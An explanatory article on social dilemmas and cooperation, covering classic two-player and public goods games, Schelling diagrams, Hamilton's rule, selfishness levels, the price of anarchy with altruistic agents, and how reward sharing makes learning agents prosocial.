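# Why prosocial action is costly, and how sharing reward gives agents a reason to care about each other

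## Why helping the group costs the helper

A social dilemma is a situation in which individuals can gain by acting selfishly even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Farmers profit by routinely giving their animals antibiotics, but the resulting antibiotic resistance harms everyone. People on a file-sharing network gain by downloading files but not by uploading them, yet the network is useless if nobody uploads. Both examples come from Willis, Du and colleagues (2023). In each, the prosocial action (the one that benefits others) leaves whoever takes it worse off. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long studied how people and animals come to help others anyway. Researchers who train artificial agents face the same problem, since an agent that maximises only its own reward has no reason to give up any of it to increase another agent's.

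### Two villagers and a forest

Game theorists describe such situations as games. A game consists of a set of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff, or reward, each player receives for every combination of actions. Willis and colleagues use the running example of a village with unrestricted access to a forest. The forest can supply only so much timber a year before it degrades, but each villager profits from every additional tree they cut down.

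In an illustrative village of two people, holding back leaves a villager one unit of wood worse off, after counting that villager's own gain from a healthier forest, and leaves the neighbour three units better off. The payoffs are as follows, with the row villager's first in each cell.

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour logs freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Villager holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Villager logs freely** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

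If the neighbour holds back, logging freely gives a villager 4 instead of 3. If the neighbour logs freely, it gives 1 instead of 0. Logging freely is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Both villagers log freely and get 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither villager gains by changing their own choice alone. Social welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards, is only 2 there, against 4 when one villager holds back and 6 when both do. Both villagers can see this and still keep logging freely, because the first to hold back drops from 1 to 0.

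A villager who holds back is said to cooperate, and one who logs freely is said to defect. Let *b* be the total benefit that one cooperative act gives to others and *c* its net cost to the actor. Here *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, called a choice's effect on other people its "externality" and its effect on the chooser its "internality". The villagers face a dilemma because these two effects have opposite signs and the externality is larger.

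These payoffs count only wood. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Dawes (1980) distinguished such external payoffs from utilities, which also include a person's feelings about conscience, norms or other people's welfare. People often cooperate in experiments with payoffs like these, and CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Social preferences* gives an example in which enough concern for the other player makes cooperation dominant. Sharing the wood could also motivate cooperation, since each villager would then benefit from the other's harvest. Without such concern or sharing, each villager still faces the payoffs in the table.

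### The conditions for a dilemma

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma by three conditions, which must hold for every agent:

1. Social welfare is higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. The agent itself does better by defecting.
3. The agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

The first condition makes cooperation good for the group, and the second means that a player gives up some reward by cooperating. The third excludes games in which a few players get all the gains from cooperation and the rest would rather everyone defected.

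The second condition can hold strictly or partially. In a strict social dilemma, such as the forest with two villagers, a player gets more reward by defecting, whatever the others choose. Universal defection is then the only Nash equilibrium, and it has the lowest social welfare of any outcome because each defection reduces the total. In a partial social dilemma, a player gets more reward by defecting against at least one combination of the others' choices, but may get more by cooperating against the rest.

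Whether a real commons is a strict dilemma can depend on how much damage people have already done. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, a herdsman who adds an animal to a common pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing. Dawes pointed out that this is a dilemma only if the total damage exceeds the herdsman's gain, and gave an example. Ten herdsmen each keep one 1,000-pound bull on a pasture. If one of them adds a second bull, every bull weighs only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of bull, a gain of 800, but the other nine herdsmen have lost 900 pounds between them, so the total weight falls by 100 pounds.

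In the same example, if ten herdsmen start with one bull each and every further bull takes another 100 pounds off each animal, the gain from adding a second bull shrinks by 100 pounds for every other herdsman who has added one. The gain reaches zero when eight others have done so and becomes a loss when all nine have. The dilemma is therefore partial, but the group's loss is still large. With eight extra bulls, the pasture carries eighteen animals of 200 pounds each, or 3,600 pounds in all, down from 10,000.

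### Three ways for cooperation to be costly

Three two-player games recur in the literature. The first, Prisoner's Dilemma, is the game in the forest table. The payoffs below come from Willis and colleagues, with the first player's reward listed first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
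| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up a gain of 1, whatever the other player does. A self-interested player will therefore defect no matter what it knows about the other player.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. If a player expects the other to swerve, driving on earns 4 instead of 3, but if they expect the other to drive on, swerving earns 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is therefore costly only when the other player cooperates. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In both, one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player would rather be the defector.

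In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player has no temptation to defect against a cooperator. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch something smaller alone. If the other hunter cooperates, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3. If the other defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. The cost of cooperating is the risk of hunting the stag alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria.

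In the last two games, the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other player cooperates. In Chicken, cooperating yields 1 + 2*p* on average and defecting yields 4*p*, so defecting is better when *p* is above one half. In Stag Hunt, the two payoffs are swapped, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard names for these motives. Greed means preferring to defect against a cooperator rather than cooperate with one. Fear means preferring mutual defection to cooperating while the other player defects. Players have a greed motive in Chicken, a fear motive in Stag Hunt, and both in Prisoner's Dilemma.

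### Contributing to a common pot

The standard example with more than two players is the public goods game. In a three-player version, each player has 1 unit and may put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. A contribution of 1 becomes 1.5, so each player, including the giver, gets 0.5 from it. The giver loses 0.5 overall and the other two gain 1 between them, so the group gains 0.5.

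| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The game is a strict social dilemma because a player gets 0.5 more by keeping the unit in every row, yet all three players do better if everyone contributes (1.5 each) than if everyone keeps (1.0 each).

For *n* players and a multiplier *m*, a player who contributes *x*ᵢ (where the *x*ⱼ are everyone's contributions, the player's own among them) receives

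$$1 - x_i + \frac{m}{n}\sum_{j} x_j .$$

One contributed unit returns *m*/*n* to the giver. The cost *c* is therefore 1 − *m*/*n*, and the benefit to others *b* is *m*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The group's gain, *b* − *c*, is *m* − 1. Contributing helps the group when *m* exceeds 1 and leaves the giver worse off when *m* is less than *n*, so the dilemma exists when *m* is between 1 and *n*. Once *m* exceeds *n*, a player gains by contributing even if nobody else does. Individual and collective rationality then coincide, and no dilemma remains. Heckathorn (1996) calls such a game "privileged", a term from the economist Mancur Olson.

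The formula also explains why cooperation is harder in large groups. With a multiplier of 1.5, the giver gets back 0.5 for each unit contributed in a group of three, 0.15 in a group of ten and 0.015 in a group of a hundred. The group's net gain is 0.5 in every case, but the giver's share of the return shrinks as the group grows. In the group of a hundred, the giver loses 98.5 per cent of the contribution for other people's benefit. Dawes describes the same problem during pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when the authorities asked residents to cycle or walk. One car adds very little to the smog that its own driver breathes, so each resident was better off driving, and those who cycled still breathed everyone else's exhaust.

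The opposite argument applies to a common resource, where each person bears a smaller share of the harm from taking too much as the group grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Commons Harvest, a Markov game, which is played over many steps and in which actions change the state of a shared environment. Learning agents collect apples from six patches. Apples regrow faster where more remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The researchers trained agents to maximise their own rewards and gradually increased their number. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed, which the paper attributes to each agent's share of the future damage becoming small enough to ignore. Crowding may also have contributed,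 since more agents were picking from the same six patches.

Dilution happens when a fixed return is divided among more people, so it doesn't occur in every large group. A lighthouse guides each ship just as well when others sail past it, so a bigger fleet doesn't reduce the benefit to a shipowner who contributes to the lighthouse.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table needs another dimension for every additional player and soon becomes unreadable. To avoid this, Schelling assumed that all players are in the same position and that only the number of cooperators matters. Two curves then describe the whole game. They plot a player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of *other* players who cooperate.

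In the three-player public goods game, as the number of other cooperators rises from zero to two, the payoff for cooperating rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the payoff for defecting rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The vertical gap between the two lines is the personal cost of cooperating, which is always 0.5 here. The upward slope shows what a player gains from other people's cooperation. Defection is dominant if its curve is higher everywhere, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on what the others do. The defection curve is higher in Stag Hunt when few others cooperate, which gives players a motive to defect called fear, and higher in Chicken when many do, which gives them a motive called greed. The right-hand end of the cooperation curve shows the payoff when everyone cooperates, and the left-hand end of the defection curve shows the payoff when everyone defects. In the public goods game,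 these are 1.5 and 1.0.

Schelling emphasized the smallest number of cooperators who do better than if everyone defected, even while others free-ride on them. Later writers call this number the minimum viable coalition size. In the public goods game, *k* contributors each receive *km*/*n*, which is more than the 1 unit they would have if nobody contributed only when *k* exceeds *n*/*m*. That takes all three players in a three-player game, where two contributors only break even, and seven players in a ten-player game. Du and colleagues observe that a dilemma with a larger minimum coalition generally needs more coordination to resolve.

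Nobody can write down these curves for a video game in which agents move around, see only part of the map and learn as they play. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) estimated them by experiment instead, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In an apple-harvesting game, they forced some agents to cooperate by stopping them from picking apples where apples were scarce. In a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans up pollution, they forced some agents to defect by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then trained the agents and plotted what cooperators and defectors earned.

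Schelling also added a dotted line for the group's average payoff, which does not always peak when everyone cooperates. One of his diagrams could represent a scheme to relieve congestion in which participants drive three days a week and take the train on the other two. The total benefit is greatest when about three-quarters of the population joins. Beyond that point the roads are already clear, so each additional participant gives up more than everyone else gains.

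### Narrower and broader definitions

Schelling's road scheme is not a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition, because their first condition requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total reward. Other writers define social dilemmas differently.

Dawes defined a social dilemma by two conditions. Defecting gives each individual a higher payoff whatever the others do, and everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The first condition excludes Chicken and Stag Hunt. Dawes deliberately left the group's total payoff out of the definition, because adding payoffs means comparing one person's gains with another's losses, and it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience against harm to a cyclist's lungs. His definition only requires comparing each person's own payoffs with one another. The objection to adding payoffs is weaker for artificial agents with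 numerical rewards, though somebody still has to decide that a point for one agent is worth as much as a point for another.

According to Willis and colleagues, the sociologist Peter Kollock used a broader definition of a social dilemma. He counted any game with a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, and called the dilemma severe when the bad outcome comes from dominant actions. This includes games with no conflict of interest. Suppose two players receive 1 each if their actions match and nothing otherwise. If both choose at random, neither can gain by changing alone, and they average one half when they could have had 1. They have failed to coordinate, but neither would have had to give up any reward to help the other.

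Hughes and colleagues used the Schelling diagram to define social dilemmas in Markov games with many players. Universal cooperation must give each player a higher reward than universal defection or being exploited by defectors, and players must have a reason to defect out of fear, greed or both. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) applies the same test to its four environments. The test does not require universal cooperation to give the highest total welfare. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which citizens pay or evade tax and the government wastes whatever it collects beyond a certain point. Total welfare is 6 when all three pay, 7 when one evades, 5 when two evade and 0 when all evade. Evading never leaves a citizen worse off than paying, so citizens need a reason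 to pay. But the best outcome has one evader, and incentives alone cannot settle who that should be. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the game as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem.

| Game | Willis and colleagues | Dawes | Kollock | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes (strict) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | Yes (partial) | No | Yes, if players may randomise | Yes |
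| Stag Hunt | Yes (partial) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching actions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Too Many Cooks in Prison | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition of Willis and colleagues has the advantage that universal cooperation is always the outcome to aim for, which leaves only the question of how to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. But which games meet the definition depends on how one measures the good of the group. If the measure is the reward of the worst-off player, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, instead of the sum of rewards, Prisoner's Dilemma no longer meets the definition. A player who switches to cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 4 but lowers the smallest reward from 1 to 0. Stag Hunt fails for the same reason. Chicken still meets the definition, because even a lone cooperator raises the smallest reward from 0 to 1.

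## How much an agent must care before cooperation pays

A villager who values the neighbour's wood as well as their own may hold back from logging, even though they lose a unit of wood by doing so. How much they must value the neighbour's wood depends on how their loss compares with the neighbour's gain.

### The threshold

Suppose agent *i* maximises its own reward plus everyone else's, with the others' rewards scaled by a weight *w*:

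$$U_i = r_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish. An agent with *w* = 1 counts everybody's reward equally, its own included, and so maximises social welfare. When the agent cooperates, its own reward falls by *c* and the others' rewards rise by *b* between them, so *U* changes by *wb* − *c*. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$wb > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

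In the forest, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 1/3. A villager with *w* = 1/2 values the four outcomes as follows.

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour logs freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Villager holds back** | 4.5 | 2 |
| **Villager logs freely** | 4 | 1.5 |

Holding back is better by half a unit in both columns, so it is now the dominant action. Each combination of actions still yields the same wood as before, so a villager who holds back while the neighbour logs freely still gets none.

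In Chicken and Stag Hunt, *b* and *c* depend on what the other player does, so *w* must be high enough for the case where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. In Chicken, that happens when the other driver swerves. Swerving too lowers a driver's payoff by 1 and raises the other's from 1 to 3, so *w* must exceed 1/2. In Stag Hunt, it happens when the other hunter defects. Cooperating then changes the payoffs by the same amounts, so the threshold is also 1/2. Both thresholds are higher than in Prisoner's Dilemma because the same sacrifice helps the other player less.

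A smaller weight still changes behaviour in these two games. With *w* = 1/4, a driver in Chicken drives on only if the chance that the other will swerve is above 0.8, up from 0.5 for a selfish driver. A stag hunter with the same weight cooperates if the chance that the other hunter will cooperate is above 0.2, down from 0.5 for a selfish hunter.

In every social dilemma that meets Willis and colleagues' definition and has finitely many players and actions, some weight *w* below 1 is enough to make cooperation pay. At *w* = 1, an agent judges an action by its full effect on social welfare, and under their first condition, cooperating increases social welfare whatever the others do. Because there are finitely many cases, all of these gains remain positive at some slightly lower weight.

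### The effect of group size

In the public goods game with *n* players and multiplier *m*, dividing a contribution's cost to the giver by its benefit to others gives the threshold

$$w > \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

With a multiplier of 1.5, this gives:

| Players | Cost *c* | Benefit to others *b* | Threshold for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 1.485 | 0.66 |

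The giver's loss almost doubles from the smallest group to the largest, but the threshold rises by only a third, because the return the giver loses goes to other people. The threshold stays below 1/*m*, which is 2/3 here, however large the group is.

The threshold falls as the group grows if each extra person gets the full benefit, as with the lighthouse. If a cooperative act lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises every other player's by 3, the threshold is 1/3 with two players, 1/27 with ten and 1/297 with a hundred.

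These figures assume that an agent gives every other player the weight *w*, however many there are. An agent might instead put a fixed weight on the others' *average* reward, so each person counts for less as the group grows. In the lighthouse case, that weight must exceed 1/3 at any group size. In the public goods game, it must exceed 1 with three players, 5.7 with ten and 66 with a hundred. An agent that cares about the others' average reward as much as its own would therefore keep its money in any group larger than three.

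### Hamilton's rule

Biologists use an inequality of the same form to explain how helping evolves. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, gives the condition for natural selection to make a trait more common. *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it as *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is relatedness. For a trait that makes animals help others, *b* is the recipient's gain in reproductive success and *c* is the helper's loss. Relatedness measures, roughly, how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the forest payoffs were numbers of offspring, a tendency to hold back would spread if the neighbours were siblings but not if they were cousins.

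Relatedness takes the place of *w*, but the animal doesn't need to care about anyone. The gene spreads because copies of it in relatives gain more than the copy in the helper loses.

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) points out that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. This is true in the forest example, where holding back costs 1 and gives 3 whatever the neighbour does, but not in Chicken or Stag Hunt. Some biologists make the rule hold exactly in such cases by redefining *b* and *c* as regression coefficients, which are statistical averages over the population. Okasha and Martens calculated the cost of a social action that a hypothetical experiment would find by measuring it directly, and it did not match the regression coefficient. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) instead derives a set of nested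 rules, which become more complicated as the effects of social behaviour on fitness do.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* nevertheless found that the simple rule always predicted correctly when altruism would evolve among robots, even though single mutations affected several traits and interacted with one another. However, costs and benefits added together in that experiment, so it did not directly test games like Chicken.

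### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines, for any game, a measure of how much players must care about each other. Each player receives its own payoff plus α times social welfare. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some social optimum (an outcome with the highest possible social welfare) is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

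In the forest, a villager facing a neighbour who holds back gets 3 + 6α from holding back and 4 + 4α from logging freely. Holding back is at least as good once α reaches 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. Social welfare includes the player's own payoff, so a unit of its own reward counts 1 + α and a unit of somebody else's counts α. Dividing one by the other gives the conversion

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

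which turns 1/2 into the familiar 1/3.

Apt and Schäfer also show how to calculate the level. For each move away from the optimum that benefits the player who makes it, they divide the player's gain by the group's loss and call this ratio the move's "appeal factor". The selfishness level is the largest such ratio. If a game has several optima, the level is the smallest result among them, leaving out any optimum from which a player would gain by moving to another optimum. When a player in the forest defects, that player gains *c* and the group loses *b* − *c*, so α is *c*/(*b* − *c*), or 1/2.

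The selfishness level measures how tempting it is to leave the optimum, not how bad the selfish outcome is. If mutual defection in the forest gave each villager 0.5 instead of 1, selfish villagers would end up with half as much wood, but the selfishness level would still be 1/2.

The selfishness level requires only that mutual cooperation be an equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than making cooperation dominant. Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but a hunter who expects the other to defect still needs *w* above 1/2 to cooperate. In Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the two requirements give the same threshold.

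Other researchers combine a player's own payoff with social welfare in different ways. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) takes a weighted average of the two, and the weight on social welfare equals *w*. Chen and Kempe (2008) used average welfare instead of the total. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) uses a scale that runs from an agent's own payoff to everyone else's. Apt and Schäfer proved that one can convert a selfishness level from any of these models to any other, but the numbers are very different. The table gives the smallest parameter at which cooperation is worthwhile in the forest and in the public goods game with a hundred players and a multiplier of 1.5.

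| Model | What the agent maximises | Forest | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on others' reward | own + *w* × others' total | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own + α × everyone's total | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Chen and Kempe | (1 − β) × own + β × everyone's average | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − δ) × own + δ × others' total | 0.25 | 0.40 |

All four numbers in the last column describe the same agent, even though it looks almost selfless on Chen and Kempe's scale and still favours itself on Caragiannis and colleagues' scale. Chen and Kempe's scale is the closest to reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a proportion *s* of its reward and shares the rest.

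### Easy games and impossible ones

The selfishness level can depend on features of a game other than the number of players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus a bonus for the player who named it and minus an equal penalty for the other. Both would do well by naming 100, but each gains by going one lower than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. With a bonus of *B*, the selfishness level is (*B* − 1)/2. This corresponds to a weight of 1/3 on the other player's reward when the bonus is 2, and 0.82 when it is 10.

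Apt and Schäfer also studied games in which the users of a facility split its cost equally. Suppose one firm has to use a facility that costs 10. A second firm can share it and pay 5, or build its own for 2. Building saves the second firm 3 but raises the total bill by 2, so the selfishness level is 3/2 = 1.5, and the second firm must put a weight of at least 0.6 on the first firm's costs. When each player uses a single facility, the selfishness level is at most c_max/(2c_min) − 1, or zero if that is negative, where c_max and c_min are the costs of the most expensive and cheapest facilities.

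Every game with finitely many actions and a single social optimum has a finite selfishness level. For some other games, no finite α works. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so social welfare is zero in every outcome, and adding a multiple of it to the payoffs changes nothing. The game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise, so its selfishness level is infinite. If they may randomise, the level is zero, because an equilibrium then exists and every outcome is equally good for the group.

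In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes any fraction *s*ᵢ of a shared resource and receives *s*ᵢ multiplied by the fraction that nobody takes. The group does best when the players take half the resource between them. Suppose two players each take a quarter. If one takes an extra 0.01, that player gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. With an extra 0.001, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, because slight overuse barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits the player.

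An infinite level means that no *w* below 1 makes the exact optimum stable, but partial concern can still bring players close to it. In the equilibrium where ten players with the same *w* take equal amounts of this resource, they take 10/(11 + 9*w*) of it in total. Selfish players get 33 per cent of the best possible total payoff, players with *w* = 1/2 get 92 per cent, and players with *w* = 0.9 get 99.8 per cent.

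Two standard models of competition between firms also have infinite levels. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the argument is the same as for the commons. In Bertrand competition, two firms choose prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. A firm that undercuts its rival by a tiny amount doubles its own profit and barely changes the joint profit. "Social welfare" in these models counts only the firms, so cooperation means forming a cartel, even though customers gain from the price war.

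### How more concern can make things worse

Caring about one another can leave a group of agents worse off. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal.

This example adapts one from Chen and colleagues. Ten households can use either of two facilities, and the users of each split its cost equally. One facility costs 1 and the other costs 19. All ten households currently use the expensive one and pay 1.90 each. A household that moves to the cheap one pays 1 and saves 0.90, but the other nine must together pay 1.90 more. With *w* = 1/2, the household counts their loss as 0.95, which is more than it would save, so it stays. The other households reason the same way, so they continue to pay 19 in total, when they would pay only 1 if they all moved.

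If the households were selfish, one would switch to the cheap facility to save 0.90. That would raise the bill for the rest, and they would follow until all ten shared the cheap facility at 0.10 each.

The caring household is right that leaving by itself would make the group pay for two facilities instead of one. Only a joint move would help, and caring about others doesn't help the households coordinate one. Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in such games with *n* players can reach *n*/(1 − *w*). For ten players, that is 10 if they are selfish (*w* = 0) and 20 if *w* = 1/2, and it grows without limit as *w* approaches 1.

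Congestion games have a milder version of the problem. Here players choose routes or machines that get slower as more people use them. When delays rise linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5+4w}{2+w},$$

which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 at *w* = 1. Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound, and Chen and colleagues gave a simple game that reaches it. At *w* = 1, their game amounts to three drivers who each choose between a short route and a detour. If all take their short routes, each trip takes 3 minutes. If all take their detours, the routes overlap and each trip takes 9. A driver who then switches back alone saves one minute but delays another driver by one minute, so a driver who counts both equally has no reason to switch.

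The guarantee gets even worse when agents care more about others than about themselves (*w* > 1). *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) summarises results on this from Caragiannis and colleagues. In terms of *w*, the price of anarchy is then 2 + *w*, which grows without limit as *w* increases.

These bounds describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, so they do not imply that concern does harm in a typical game. In linear congestion games, the cost of the *best* equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + *w*) times the minimum, and this bound improves from 2 to 1 as *w* rises from 0 to 1. According to Chen and colleagues, altruistic players are less willing to make a change that hurts others, so more outcomes become stable, both better and worse. The selfishness level depends only on whether some equilibrium is optimal, so if one value of α makes an optimal outcome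 stable, every larger value does too.

If concern for others makes cooperation each agent's dominant strategy, universal cooperation is the only equilibrium, so the trap cannot occur. The households' game is not a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition, because a household that moves to the cheap facility alone raises the group's total cost. Too Many Cooks in Prison does not meet the same condition, and its agents can also care enough and still fail to coordinate.

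### Where altruism helps in congestion games

The result reverses when every player picks just one facility from the same list, as when people choose which machine will run their job. Suppose two drivers choose between a road that always takes 2 minutes and a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If both use the second road, each takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. A selfish driver gains nothing by moving to the first road, but the move would save the other driver a minute. A driver with any positive *w* therefore moves, and the total falls to 3 minutes.

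For linear delays, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in these games is 4/(3 + *w*) for *w* between 0 and 1, so it falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 at *w* = 1. It rises again at higher *w*, and above *w* = 7/3 the guarantee is worse than for selfish players. The improvement also depends on players not randomising. Chen and colleagues found that, at every level of altruism, there are equilibria with randomising players in which the total delay is almost twice the minimum.

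The effect of altruism also depends on how much traffic each player adds. Bilò reports that Chen and Kempe showed that altruism lowers the price of anarchy when there are infinitely many players who each add a negligible amount. Uneven concern raises the price of anarchy. Bilò proved that it is exactly 17/3 in linear congestion games if players may care about some people and not others, though never about anyone more than themselves, whereas it never exceeds 3 when everyone has the same *w* of at most 1.

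### Valuing fairness instead of the total

An agent that maximises total welfare doesn't mind who bears the cost. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each reward with its logarithm, so the agent maximises

$$\log r_i + w\sum_{j\neq i}\log r_j .$$

A logarithm measures proportional change, so going from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The objective therefore favours agents who have little.

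Let *R* be the reward for mutual cooperation, *T* the reward for defecting against a cooperator and *S* the reward for cooperating with a defector. With ordinary rewards, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *w* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). Xu and colleagues show that with logarithms the condition becomes

$$w \ge \frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

This threshold is always lower when *T* > *R* > *S*. The logarithm requires positive rewards, so suppose everyone in the forest example gets one extra unit of wood in every outcome. Villagers now get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting against a cooperator raises a villager's own wood by a quarter and cuts the neighbour's by three-quarters. The threshold falls from 1/3 to 0.16.

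However, cooperating with a defector becomes harder to justify, because it halves the villager's own wood, from 2 to 1, to help a neighbour who ends up with 5. It is worthwhile only if *w* is above 0.76. For any weight between 0.16 and 0.76, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the fairness objective turns Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The thresholds also depend on where the reward scale starts. With ten extra units of wood instead of one, they are 0.28 and 0.40. The selfishness level, by contrast, doesn't change when everyone receives a fixed extra amount.

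*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general formula. It raises each reward to a power ρ, takes the weighted sum and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, the formula ranks outcomes as a weighted sum of logarithms would, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off agent's reward counts.

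In a Markov game, an agent may earn nothing for a while because it is doing something useful for the group. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the logarithm to each agent's expected discounted reward over the whole game instead of to its reward at each step. During training, an action's effect on another agent then counts for less if that agent expects to earn more.

The experiment used seven agents in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody clears the pollution. With *w* = 1, agents trained on the fairness objective collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, while agents trained on total welfare collected about 40. In the total-welfare group, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and one close to 1 means one agent has nearly everything.

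A group that maximised total apples would collect at least as many as a group with any other goal, so the gap must come from how well the agents learned. Xu and colleagues think agents rewarded for everyone's apples struggled to learn which of their actions helped, because they received much of their reward regardless of what they did. The fairness objective reduces this problem by scaling down the rewards of others. The researchers acknowledge that a more recent learning algorithm might have improved the total-welfare group's results, and that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity.

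The same problem may explain the results when the researchers varied *w* under the fairness objective. With their better-performing algorithm, agents with *w* = 0.7 collected the most apples. Those with *w* = 1 collected the fewest and shared them least equally, though still far more equally than the group trained on total welfare.

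## Building concern for others into learning agents

An agent with a high enough weight *w* on others' reward will cooperate. Learning agents get their goals from the rewards they receive in training, so researchers make them care about others by changing those rewards, since they cannot write *w* directly into a neural network.

In most of the experiments below, the agent is a neural network that takes in what it can see and gives a probability for each action. At first it acts almost at random. As it plays, a second network predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The learning algorithm compares this prediction with the reward the agent receives, counting later rewards slightly less. It then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. An intrinsic reward is an extra term that the designer adds to the environment's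 reward before the algorithm makes this comparison. If an agent eats an apple worth 1 and the extra term is −0.4, the algorithm adjusts the network as if the apple had been worth 0.6. Researchers still count the apple as 1 when they measure how well the group did.

### A share of the partner's reward

The simplest extra term is a share of what the other agent earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents to maximise

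$$U_i = (1-a)\,r_i + a\,r_j ,$$

which is the same as giving the partner's reward a weight of *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*). A selfish agent has *a* = 0, and an agent with *a* = 1/2 counts both rewards equally. The agent must see its partner's reward throughout training.

In Stag Hunt, a designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's own reward, can still have reason to make it prosocial. In one version of the game, two agents who hunt together get 2 each, and an agent who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent who hunts alone is gored by the stag and loses, say, 2. A selfish agent therefore hunts only if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is above 0.75. For an agent with *w* = 1, which values its partner's reward as much as its own, the threshold is 0.375, because it also counts the partner's loss if the partner hunts alone.

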